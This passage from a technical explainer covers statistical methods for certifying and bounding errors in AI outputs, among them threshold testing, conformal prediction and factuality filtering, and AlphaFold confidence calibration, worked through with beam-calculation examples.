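If the rule accepts 60% of outputs, the firm has to check about 500 to get 299 accepted ones. Its archive therefore cannot support a limit of 0.1%, even if the model never makes a mistake. Ten calculations from the same template also provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones, as the later section on correlated errors discusses.

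### Choosing the threshold without breaking the bound

The firm will want to try several thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most outputs. If it chooses the threshold with the same verdicts that it uses to compute the bound, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Suppose a firm wants at most 5% of the calculations it accepts to be wrong, but its error score is worthless, and slightly more than 5% are wrong at every threshold. The firm tries thresholds that accept the 59, 93, 124 and 153 calculations with the lowest scores. These thresholds pass if the accepted calculations contain at most 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors respectively. Each threshold has just under a 5% chance of passing wrongly, but the chance that at least one passes is about 10.6%, and it grows as the firm tries more thresholds.

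*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) fixes this by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the limit α. The firm computes a p-value for each threshold, which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly α. It then applies a correction that keeps the chance of certifying even one bad threshold at or below δ. Because this guarantee covers all the certified thresholds at once, the firm can choose freely among them, even by looking at the same data again.

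The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, tests each of N thresholds at level δ/N. With 20 thresholds and δ = 5%, each p-value has to be 0.25% or lower. A threshold with no errors then needs 597 accepted cases, instead of 299, to support a limit of 1%.

Fixed sequence testing avoids this drawback. The firm lists its thresholds from strictest to most lenient before it sees any verdicts, tests each in order at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can therefore certify a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the example with the worthless score, the chance of a false certificate falls from 10.6% to 4.8%.

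Testing the strictest threshold first can also leave the firm with no rule. If that threshold accepts only 40 archived cases, the bound is 7.2% even with no errors, so a test for a 5% limit fails at the first step and the procedure stops. The firm can use a separate batch of outputs, which needs no verdicts, to estimate how many cases each threshold will accept, and then start at one that accepts enough.

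Several recent methods for language models use these tools. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests thresholds in a fixed order for tasks such as extracting structured data. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets two thresholds so that an AI judge can send uncertain cases to a second kind of evaluation before abstaining. The observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

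*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also tries choosing the threshold on one set of cases and certifying it on another. This uses the whole 5% on a single test but leaves fewer cases for that test, and certification succeeded in only 12 of 20 splits of the data. The guarantee covers the complete frozen system, from generating candidate answers to searching for Lean proofs, so a firm that upgrades the model or rewrites the prompt needs a new certificate.

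For losses other than right or wrong, such as the fraction of a report's figures that are incorrect, the exact binomial bound doesn't apply. The simplest substitute is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the p-value

exp(−2n(α − r)²)

when the average loss r is below α. It is very weak for small limits. With α = 1% and no loss at all in 300 cases, the p-value is 0.94, and the firm would need almost 15,000 such cases to reach 0.05. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a sharper version, the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which gives 0.049 for the same 300 cases.

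### Split conformal prediction

An engineer who needs to know how far a beam will sag may prefer an interval to a verdict of "accepted". Conformal prediction methods build such intervals from ranked errors on a calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used form, split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the data used to build the model.

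Suppose the firm has 99 archived beam calculations with trusted values and wants 90% coverage. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each case, compute the difference between the trusted value and the model's value, as a percentage of the model's value.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say it is 8%.
4. For a new calculation, report the model's value plus or minus 8%.

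For the beam with a calculated sag of 13.9 millimetres, the interval runs from 12.8 to 15.0 millimetres. For other numbers of cases, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This interval covers the true value 90% of the time if the cases are exchangeable and no two errors are equal. Under those conditions, the new calculation's unknown error is equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest, when combined with the 99 old errors. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, which means it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The probability of this is 90/100. Ties can only increase the coverage.

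The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. A bad model has large errors, so the 90th smallest error is large and the interval is wide. The size of the calibration set limits the coverage the firm can target. The firm needs at least 9 cases for 90% coverage, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list and the interval is infinite.

The interval also doesn't show how large the misses are. If 5% of the calculations contain a unit error that makes the result ten times too large or too small, a 90% interval can miss all of them and still meet its stated coverage. At 99% coverage with 99 archived cases, the largest error sets the width, so a single unit error would make every interval very wide.

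The method also works when the model chooses from a list. The score is then 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. If the score at the required position is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives four steel sections probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

### Coverage with the archive the firm actually has

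The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have collected, as well as over new calculations. The firm has only one archive. If the errors in it happened to be smaller than usual, the 90th smallest error is too small, and every interval is too narrow for as long as the firm uses that archive.

Vladimir Vovk worked out how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. With 99 cases and a 90% target, it follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of

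√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.03.

Coverage of 87% or 93% would therefore not be unusual, and there is roughly a 6% chance of coverage below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

A firm that can't collect that many can use a wider interval. If it takes the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th, the chance that coverage is below 90% drops to about 2.5%. Like the threshold rules, the interval then has a guarantee that specifies both the coverage and the risk of an unlucky archive.

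Methods for accepting outputs can differ in the same way. *Learn then Test* certifies the particular rule the firm will use. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method whose guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. Its experiments showed no practical advantage over *Learn then Test* when both methods were held to the same guarantee, although an average guarantee should be easier to meet and so let more outputs through.

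### Conformal risk control

A miss can be partial. Suppose an AI reviewer highlights the lines of a code patch that look faulty, and the loss is the share of real bugs that it fails to highlight. Raising a setting λ makes the reviewer highlight more lines and miss fewer bugs. The firm wants the reviewer to miss at most 10% of the bugs per patch on average.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also explain, takes the smallest λ whose average loss on n calibration cases is at most

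α − (B − α)/n,

where B is the largest possible loss. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and n = 1,000, the average loss has to be 0.0991 or less. The small reduction amounts to treating the next patch as a total failure when choosing λ. With 99 cases the limit is 0.0909, which allows a total loss of 9 across the calibration set, and adding 1 for the new patch gives 10 out of 100.

The proof again relies on exchangeability. If the firm already knew the new patch's bugs, it could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all 100 patches at or below 10%. Since the new patch is exchangeable with the others, its expected loss at that λ would be at most 10%. The firm's actual λ is at least as high, because the firm assumed the worst about the new patch. A higher λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the actual λ is also at most 10%.

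The last step requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The error rate among accepted outputs can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove ten right answers and no wrong ones. The firm could instead count a loss of 1 whenever an output is both accepted and wrong, and average over all outputs, accepted or not. This loss meets the requirement, but bounding it gives a weaker guarantee about the accepted outputs. If at most 2% of all outputs are accepted and wrong, and the rule accepts 40% of outputs, up to 5% of the accepted ones may be wrong.

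### Returning several candidate answers

A language model can write too many different answers to an open question to list them all and compare each with a threshold. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead builds a set by drawing answers from the model one at a time. The method discards any answer whose estimated quality is too low or that is too similar to one already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws.

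The procedure has three settings, for similarity, quality and stopping. To choose them, Quach and colleagues run many combinations on calibration questions and count how often the set contains no acceptable answer. *Learn then Test* certifies the combinations whose failure rate is below a limit ε, with confidence 1 − δ. From the certified combinations, they pick the one that best combines small sets with few wasted draws.

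If the draws were independent and each had a known probability p of being acceptable, the required number would be log ε / log(1 − p), rounded up. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, five draws would be enough. In practice, p is unknown and varies between questions. In the earlier invented example, the model made the same mistake every time on 8 of 100 calculations. No number of draws would bring the failure rate below 8%, so a 5% target cannot be met, and the procedure should usually report that it found no valid setting.

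Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with models that are now old, such as LLaMA-13B. Average failure rates over 100 trials stayed at or below the target. On trivia, using the model's own likelihoods to decide when to stop drawing answers gave sets that were, averaged over the targets, less than half the size of those from a fixed number of draws. On the two tasks with longer texts, a fixed number of draws gave sets of competitive size. "Acceptable" was also defined narrowly. A summary counted as acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with a human one, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the summary was true.

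For technical work, such a set is most useful if someone can easily find the right answer in it. Five candidate patches are helpful when good tests exist, but a mathematician given five long proofs, at least one of them probably valid, could have five times the work. A short set of numbers can also show why the answer is uncertain. If the engineer receives 13.9 and 2.8 millimetres, the factor of five is a strong hint to check whether the beam's ends are clamped. Quach and colleagues also select individual sentences that are likely to be right, which is more important for long outputs.

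### Why coverage for every individual case is impossible

The engineer wants 90% coverage for this particular beam, but no method can usefully guarantee that without further assumptions. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved this, and Barber and colleagues restate it. The main idea behind the result fits the firm's situation well.

Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every beam, whatever the data look like, and the new beam spans 6.037 metres. Suppose also that there is a second world, identical except that the true sag of beams very close to that span could be anything from zero to a kilometre. Such beams make up one in a million cases, so an archive of 500 has a 99.95% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the firm can't tell which world it is in.

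The guarantee must also hold in the second world, so the interval for this beam must cover, on average, at least 90% of the range up to a kilometre. Since the archive nearly always looks the same in both worlds, the interval must be almost as wide in the ordinary world. The same argument works for any larger distance, so the interval's expected length is infinite.

The second world is implausible because sag changes smoothly with span. If the firm assumes smoothness, nearby cases become informative, and Barber and colleagues cite methods that approach coverage for each individual case as the archive grows. But the model's errors must also change smoothly. If a model misreads a unit only when the load is in pounds per foot, its errors jump between those cases and the rest.

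A comparable limit applies to the probability that one particular output is right. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* lists similar impossibility results for the average outcome at a given set of features. If the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that average is the probability that the answer is right.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

The firm can still get a guarantee for each group it names in advance. For groups that don't overlap, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend running split conformal prediction separately in each. The ranking proof then applies within the group. If the archive has only 20 calculations of welded connections, the 19th smallest error sets the group's 90% interval. Coverage averages 19/21, or 90.5%, but varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. A 99% interval for this group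 would be infinite.

Groups often overlap, as when a beam calculation has mixed units. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) builds on an earlier procedure by Gibbs and colleagues that handles this overlap. The procedure fits one formula for the cutoff, with a term for each group. For example, an invented formula might start from an error of 5%, subtract 1 point for beams and add 9 points for mixed units, so a beam calculation with mixed units gets an interval of plus or minus 13%. The procedure includes the new case in the fit, trying each error it might have. This serves the same purpose as the extra case in the ranking proof.

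This gives 90% coverage among all beams and also among all calculations with mixed units. It doesn't guarantee 90% for beams with mixed units unless the firm defines that combination as a separate group, and the archive's six such cases are too few to establish much about it. Exact coverage also requires a little randomness in setting the cutoff, because without it the intervals tend to be too wide.

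The firm could also group outputs by verdict (right or wrong) instead of by input. It could take 99 archived calculations that were wrong, sort their error scores, and accept a new output only if its score is below the 5th smallest. By the same ranking argument, a new wrong calculation has a 5% chance of being accepted. This limits the share of wrong outputs that are accepted, but the error rate among accepted outputs also depends on the base rate of wrong outputs. Suppose the rule accepts 60% of right outputs. If 30% of all outputs are wrong, 3.4% of the accepted ones are wrong, but if 60% of all outputs are wrong, the figure is 11%.

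### A 2026 test on black-box systems

Mouzouni applied conformal prediction to AI systems that outsiders can only query. The method samples several answers to each question, for example ten, groups equivalent answers and ranks them by how often they occur. A person then marks the top answer to each of 50 to 100 questions right or wrong. The "reliability level" is the number of right top answers divided by n + 1, where n is the number of questions checked.

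The tests covered five models and five benchmarks. GPT-4.1 had a reliability level of 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 96.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano had 89.8% on GSM8K and 66.5% on the multi-subject exam MMLU. Two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small, ranged from 66.7% on MMLU to 95.4% on GSM8K. Stopping as soon as the ranking was clear reduced the cost of the queries by about half. These models are well behind current ones, so their reliability levels are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure would work unchanged on a newer system.

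Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the top answer is right. This is true on average over calibration sets, but a user can't rely on the level from a single set as a lower bound. If a system's top answer is right 90% of the time, a reliability level based on 50 checked questions will be above 90% in 43% of cases. If 47 of the 50 answers are right, the level is 92%, while the exact binomial method gives a lower bound of only 85% at 95% confidence. A company that uses the level to decide whether to deploy a system should therefore use the binomial figure instead.

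Mouzouni also reports coverage above 93% in every configuration for questions that the model could solve. This excludes questions on which the model never produces the right answer, including those where it confidently repeats a mistake that sampling can't detect. The coverage level also describes a system across a whole task. For a single question, the informative measure is the size of the answer set, which is larger when the model's answers vary more.

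### Choosing a method

A reliable deterministic check, where one exists, is better than any of these methods. Tan's worked example is a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the part's geometry had to pass 23 such checks, none of which required a calibration set. Tan reserves statistical acceptance for recurring work with a fixed model configuration and trusted reference verdicts. The methods in this section can't be calibrated for a one-off design because it has no population of similar cases.

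For recurring work, the choice of method depends mainly on what the user will do with the result. Someone who weighs the effort of checking against the harm of an error needs a probability, and Platt scaling is the sensible default below about 1,000 cases. Someone who uses a number in a further calculation needs a conformal interval. A firm that lets accepted outputs through without review should have a certified threshold. If it calibrates once and relies on the result for years, it should also prefer a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence to one that holds on average, because an archive that happened to be unrepresentative would affect every decision in that time. If it recalibrates often on fresh cases, these chance errors tend to average out.

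The firm might combine these methods by using 200 of its 500 cases to fit a Platt curve and choose a threshold, and keeping the other 300 for the guarantee. Suppose the threshold accepts 200 of those 300, and 4 of the accepted calculations are wrong. The firm can then state, with 95% confidence, that at most 4.5% of accepted calculations are wrong. If engineers only see intervals for accepted calculations, the firm should compute them from those 200 accepted cases, since coverage over all calculations doesn't imply coverage over the accepted ones.

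If 4.5% is too high, the firm can check more cases or look for a better error score. With ten times as many cases and the same observed error rate of 2%, the bound would fall to 2.6%. Checking more cases can't be expected to bring it below 2%, so a limit of 1% would require a stricter threshold, a score that ranks errors better, or a better model.

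## Bounds for long outputs made of many steps

Suppose a derivation has 20 steps and each step is right with probability 99%. The chance that the whole derivation is right is then between 80% and 99%. It is 99% if the errors always occur together, in the same 1% of derivations. It is 80% if no derivation contains more than one error, because then 20 × 1% = 20% of derivations contain exactly one. If the steps fail independently, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

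The lower limit holds however the errors are related, but it falls quickly as steps are added. For 100 steps it is 0%, compared with 37% under independence. The 82% also holds without independence if each step has a 99% chance of being right when all earlier steps are right, because multiplying those chances gives exactly the chance that the whole output is right.

Bounding each step separately doesn't save any checking. To show at 95% confidence that at most 5% of derivations are wrong, the engineering firm could show that each step has an error rate of at most 0.25%. That requires checking about 1,200 independent steps and finding no errors. If the firm counts whole derivations, it needs 59 without an error, which contain 1,180 steps. Counting whole derivations also avoids assumptions about how errors cluster within a derivation. The exact binomial bound from the previous section is therefore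 the better choice for a single verdict on a long output.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A user may still want the good parts of an output that contains an error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed conformal factuality, which deletes doubtful claims until the rest is probably right. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the output into separate claims.
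2. Each claim gets a score, which here is higher when the claim is more likely to be right. One option is to generate several more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim.
3. For each archived output, people mark every claim right or wrong. The method then finds the lowest cutoff that would delete all the wrong claims in that output.
4. It sorts these cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one at the same position as in split conformal prediction.
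5. In a new output, it deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff, and a language model merges the rest into a text.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes five claims about the steel beam, and the firm generates ten more answers to see how often each claim recurs.

| Claim | Answers that repeat it | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| The beam's stiffness is 12,160 kN·m² | 6 | yes |
| The sag at the middle is 13.9 mm | 9 | yes |
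| The sag limit is 16.7 mm | 10 | yes |
| The beam stays within the limit | 9 | yes |
| Each support carries 60 kN | 4 | no, it carries 30 kN |

The firm has 99 archived reports and sets α = 10%, so it takes the 90th cutoff, which is 7 in this example. The filter deletes the wrong claim about the supports, but also the correct one about the stiffness. A cutoff of 5 would have been enough for this report, but the firm can't know that without checking the claims.

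By the same ranking argument as for conformal intervals, a new report needs a cutoff of 7 or less at least 90% of the time. This guarantees that at least 90% of filtered outputs contain no wrong claims, on average over new outputs and over the archives the firm might have collected. This is stricter than a guarantee that 90% of claims are right. If every filtered output had 20 claims and one output in ten contained a single error, 99.5% of the claims would be right.

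The guarantee covers only the text that remains after deletions. An empty output therefore counts as correct, and deleting a caveat can make the remaining text misleading even if every sentence in it is true. The guarantee also requires trustworthy verdicts and a merging step that neither adds nor removes claims. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 50 outputs from each of three datasets themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research.

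On biographies written by GPT-4, the filter raised the share of outputs with no wrong claims from about 25% to 80% and kept around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, which were easier, deleting about 10% of the claims raised the share from about 75% to 90%. But when Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset into just 25 outputs for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of error-free outputs varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a single cutoff could easily miss its target by that much.

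### Why a derivation needs a dependency graph

In the beam example, the filtered report gives a sag of 13.9 mm without the stiffness used to calculate it, so the reader can no longer check the number. The problem is worse in a proof. The usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes √2 = p/q, derives p² = 2q² and concludes that p² is even. If a filter deletes p² = 2q², the claim that p² is even has no justification.

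Filtering claims one by one can also leave a correct conclusion even though the only argument for it was wrong. Suppose the model treats the beam's ends as clamped, calculates a sag of 2.8 mm and concludes that the beam stays within the 16.7 mm limit. The conclusion is true, since the correct sag is 13.9 mm. If the filter deletes only the 2.8 mm, all the remaining claims are right, but the model never gave a valid reason for it.

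*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each claim to every claim that rests on it. The filter deletes every claim below the cutoff and then every claim that rests on a deleted one, directly or indirectly. The guarantee is also stronger, because each remaining claim must be correct and must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the remaining claims before it.

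In the beam report, the sag depends on the stiffness, and the conclusion depends on the sag and the limit. With a cutoff of 7, the filter deletes the stiffness and therefore also the sag and the conclusion, leaving only the 16.7 mm limit.

The graph can also lower the cutoff, because a wrong claim with a high score disappears if it rests on a claim with a low score. If this reduced the firm's cutoff from 7 to 6, all four correct claims would survive. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used a score that mixes a claim's own frequency with the median frequency of the claims that rest on it. The stiffness has a frequency of 6, and the two claims that depend on it each have 9. With equal weights, its score rises to 7.5. (The firm would then have to recompute the cutoff with the new scores.)

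The graph is hardest to build for the long outputs that need it most. Rubin-Toles and colleagues used GPT-4o to build it and report that it performed poorly on outputs containing many claims. They also note that the validity of a step depends on context, since a research proof can leave out arithmetic that a school exercise must include. Source code may suit the method better, because compiling a program is a simple test of whether its parts fit together.

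### Different guarantees for different questions

A single cutoff for all questions can fail on the difficult ones. Cherian and colleagues, whose method for overlapping groups appears in the previous section, tested this on biographies, allowing up to three false claims in each. With a single cutoff, the error rate varied with the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page. Adapting the cutoff to popularity brought the error rate close to the target in every group. The filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

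The method can also vary the stated probability, choosing a level for each question that should keep at least 70% of the claims rather than using 90% for every question. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the stated probability that no unsupported claim remained ranged from 50% to 85% and was well calibrated.

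A lightly edited answer with a calibrated probability of 63% is more useful than a nearly empty text. The reader has to decide whether 63% is enough, and it isn't for someone who needs 90%.

Better scores keep more text without lowering the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible. At a fixed 90% level, the combination kept 39% of claims on average, while the frequency score alone kept 24%. Their calibration sets were also much larger than Mohri and Hashimoto's, with 2,354 medical questions. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the medical answers and judged whether reference answers supported their claims, and language models had written some of those references. The guarantee therefore applies to GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts, which may miss some of its own mistakes.

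### Strict targets and 202 mathematics problems

Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, trained a score for the filter that uses the dependency graph. Training depends on how a small change in the score affects the result, but the filter either keeps a claim or deletes it. They therefore replaced each of these decisions with a smooth approximation during training and used the original filter afterwards. The score combines up to 30 features, such as a claim's frequency, its position in the derivation and its connections in the graph.

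The method was tested on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 competition mathematics problems. Two annotators checked the graphs and labeled the claims. Before filtering, 81.2% of the solutions were entirely correct, and each contained 7.3 claims on average. The table gives the average number of claims left per solution after filtering.

| Target share of error-free solutions | Frequency score | Trained score |
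|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 (46%) | 5.99 (82%) |
| 95% | 1.44 (20%) | 2.31 (32%) |
| 97% | 0.73 (10%) | 1.76 (24%) |

No measured share of error-free solutions fell more than half a percentage point below its target. Raising the share from 81% to 90% meant deleting more than half of all claims with the frequency score, but only 18% with the trained score. At 97%, using the trained score also meant deleting most of the text.

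At targets of 98% and 99%, the trained filter deleted every claim. Hittesdorf and colleagues attribute this to the small number of calibration cases. Even if all 202 solutions had been used for calibration, the cutoff for a 99% target would have been the second strictest of the 202, and the cutoff for 98% the fourth strictest. Four solutions with a wrong claim at the very top of the scale would then have made the filter delete every claim at the 98% target. About 38 of the 202 solutions contained an error.

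Errors that the model makes consistently are especially damaging here. In one solution, a false claim appeared in all five of the answers generated for comparison, so it had the highest possible frequency. The firm would have the same problem if its model treated every beam as clamped. The filter keeps the mistake when the target is lenient, but a strict target can push the cutoff so high that the filter removes everything, even from reports without the mistake.

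The frequency score can also penalise unusual but valid methods. One solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. All 12 of its claims were right, but the model rarely used this approach again. At a 94% target, the frequency score kept none of them, while the trained score kept nine.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Hittesdorf and colleagues tuned the training separately for each target, and with only 202 problems, this may make the trained score look better than it is. The gains were mostly smaller on a second dataset of 710 problems with shorter reasoning. At a 95% target, the share of claims kept rose from 41.5% to 46.3%, but at 92% the frequency score kept 61.3% of claims and the trained score kept 52.7%.

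### Calibration claims from another model

A firm might want to reuse somebody else's annotated claims, since labeling its own is expensive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, which received a reference text with each question. They set one cutoff from GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had annotated, and another from Qwen3-4B's own answers to 50 questions.

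With the GPT-4 claims, the share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was particularly large on a set of 1,050 mathematics problems. Filtering with some scores that measure whether the reference text supports a claim still met the target, but kept far fewer correct claims. The results also changed when other small models wrote the answers, so a firm can't rely on these scores to make borrowed calibration data safe.

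A second test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the biographies with plausible false ones. As this proportion grew, the share of error-free outputs dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target. With 25% false claims in the test outputs, 10% in the calibration set was not enough. But many more outputs were then empty when the target was met, because the scores couldn't separate the false claims from the correct ones.

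Chen and colleagues point out that empty outputs inflate the usual success measure. Suppose a filter leaves 60% of outputs empty, and a quarter of the others contain an error. Then 0.4 × 25% = 10% of all outputs contain an error, and the filter meets a 90% target. But a user who reads only the outputs that still contain text will find an error in one of every four. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how often any text remains, how often that text is free of errors, and whether it contains enough information to answer the question.

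A larger model doesn't necessarily score claims better, and in the Qwen3 family, using a larger one made the results worse. On the biographies, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did at least as well as the language models. By the paper's estimates, it needed about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, one of the more efficient language models in the comparison. Such a model is therefore a sensible first choice when a trusted reference text exists, but a new derivation often has none.

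### Rewriting a failed step

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for scientific text that checks each step as the model writes it. The checks include fixed rules, such as conservation of energy and consistent units, and a neural network's assessment of the logic. If a step fails, the model writes a new one from the steps that have already passed, which can repair an argument in a way that deleting claims can't. A conformal filter with a dependency graph then deletes doubtful claims from the finished text.

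On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, Mo and colleagues report that with their method 91.7% of the output was scientifically valid and 50.1% of the final answers were right, compared with 76.8% and 45.8% for GPT-4 without it. At a 90% target, the method kept 80% of claims, compared with 65% for filtering claims independently. It took an average of 2.16 solution attempts, about 16 checks and 53 seconds per problem.

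The improvement in accuracy is doubtful. The method ran on Doubao, and the paper doesn't report Doubao's accuracy without the method, so part of the difference from GPT-4 may come from the model. In the paper's comparison of components, checking and rewriting steps without the other parts gave a higher accuracy, 51.8%, but a validity of only 82.4%. Some numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. For example, GPT-4's accuracy is 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another.

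The gap between validity and accuracy matters more to a user. If the 91.7% counts whole answers, at least 41.6% were scientifically valid but didn't reach the right result. The paper's definition of validity allows this, because a true and well-supported statement counts as valid even if it's irrelevant to the question.

Retrying also affects calibration, because a model that retries until a check passes tends to leave the errors that the check can't detect. The calibration set must consist of outputs from the full procedure, including retries, because a cutoff calibrated on first attempts could be too lenient.

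### When filtering is worth the loss of text

Deleting a few doubtful items from a report of loosely connected claims, such as a literature summary or a list of separate design checks, can leave something useful. In that case, the firm should compare how much text remains at several targets before choosing one. In the mathematics experiment, raising the target from 90% to 95% cut the share of claims kept using the trained score from 82% to 32%, a loss few users would accept for five percentage points.

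The final answer of a derivation usually depends on nearly every earlier step. If the filter uses a dependency graph, deleting any of those steps also removes the answer. An engineer who only needs the sag of a beam therefore gains little from filtering compared with a certified rule that accepts or rejects the whole calculation. Such a rule can also ignore errors in side remarks, if the firm's definition of an error allows it, whereas the filter's cutoff must be strict enough to remove them.

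Filtering is more helpful for a long proof that fails as a whole. The steps that survive along with every earlier step they depend on form a partial argument that is probably sound, and a mathematician can start reading at the first deleted step. She still has to check that step, because the filter also deletes many correct ones.

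## Bounds for numerical predictions

An engineer who receives a number usually wants to know how far off it may be. A conformal interval can provide a margin of error, but its simplest form applies the same percentage to every calculation. A case-specific error estimate can come from a model trained to predict its own errors, the spread of many runs, or a mathematical bound computed from the answer itself.

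### What AlphaFold's confidence predicts

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein, which is a chain of units called residues. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which is its prediction of the residue's lDDT. The lDDT measures how well the predicted structure matches the experimental one near that residue.

*Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains how to compute the lDDT. The calculation takes all pairs of atoms within 15 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of each other in the experimental structure and checks whether the prediction has the same distance to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The lDDT is the average of the four success rates. If a residue has 20 such distances and the prediction preserves 14, 17, 19 and 20 of them at the four tolerances, its lDDT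 is (70 + 85 + 95 + 100)/4 = 87.5. AlphaFold 2 uses only one central carbon atom per residue for this, while AlphaFold 3 uses all atoms.

The developers had the experimental structures during training, so they could compute the true lDDT of each prediction. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a separate part of the network learned to predict this score from the 384 numbers that AlphaFold 2 computes for each residue. This part resembles the probes described earlier, except that it predicts how accurate an output is instead of whether it is right or wrong.

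A pLDDT above 90 counts as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low and anything below 50 as very low. A score of 90 doesn't mean that the residue has a 90% chance of being in the right place. *Fold or flop* (2026) points out that the score reflects only local accuracy. If a protein consists of two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, both parts can have scores above 90 even if the predicted angle between them is wrong.

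The score predicts lDDT well. Its developers compared the two on 10,215 recent protein chains that they had kept out of training. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports good calibration and a correlation of about 0.76 from this test. *SimpleFold* (2025), which introduces a later model with its own pLDDT, reports a correlation of 0.77.

### Errors in high-confidence regions

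*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compares AlphaFold 2's predictions with X-ray experiments on protein crystals. It lays each prediction over the published structure and measures how far each residue's central carbon atom is from its experimental position. The last row of the table compares two crystals of the same protein in which the molecules pack differently.

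| pLDDT | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of one protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is informative, but one in ten residues with very high confidence was off by more than 2 Å. Some of this disagreement is not prediction error, since 5% of residues differ by that much even between two experiments. The lower rows are less certain because 86% of the residues in the sample had scores above 90, leaving few for those rows. In AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90.

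These errors are compatible with good calibration because lDDT measures distances between nearby atoms rather than their absolute positions. If AlphaFold rotates one half of a protein slightly, the distances within each half remain right, but atoms far from the hinge can be several ångströms out of place. Terwilliger and colleagues found that distances between nearby atoms were typically off by 0.1 Å, and distances of about 50 Å by 0.7 Å. Users who need atomic positions therefore have to measure position errors directly.

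Side chains, the parts of a residue that stick out from the main chain, often determine whether a drug molecule fits. Where pLDDT was at least 70, 20% of predicted side chains differed substantially from the published structure. Terwilliger and colleagues checked which of these were real mistakes against 102 experimental electron density maps they had computed without the published structures. At least 7% of the side chains were clearly incompatible with the maps, compared with 2% for pairs of crystals. The rate was also 7% for residues that the original publications singled out by name.

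The errors also have long tails, meaning a small fraction are enormous. Such a distribution would mislead an engineer used to "plus or minus two standard deviations", so Terwilliger and colleagues recommend stating both the median error and the share of very large errors.

### AlphaFold 3 and unfamiliar proteins

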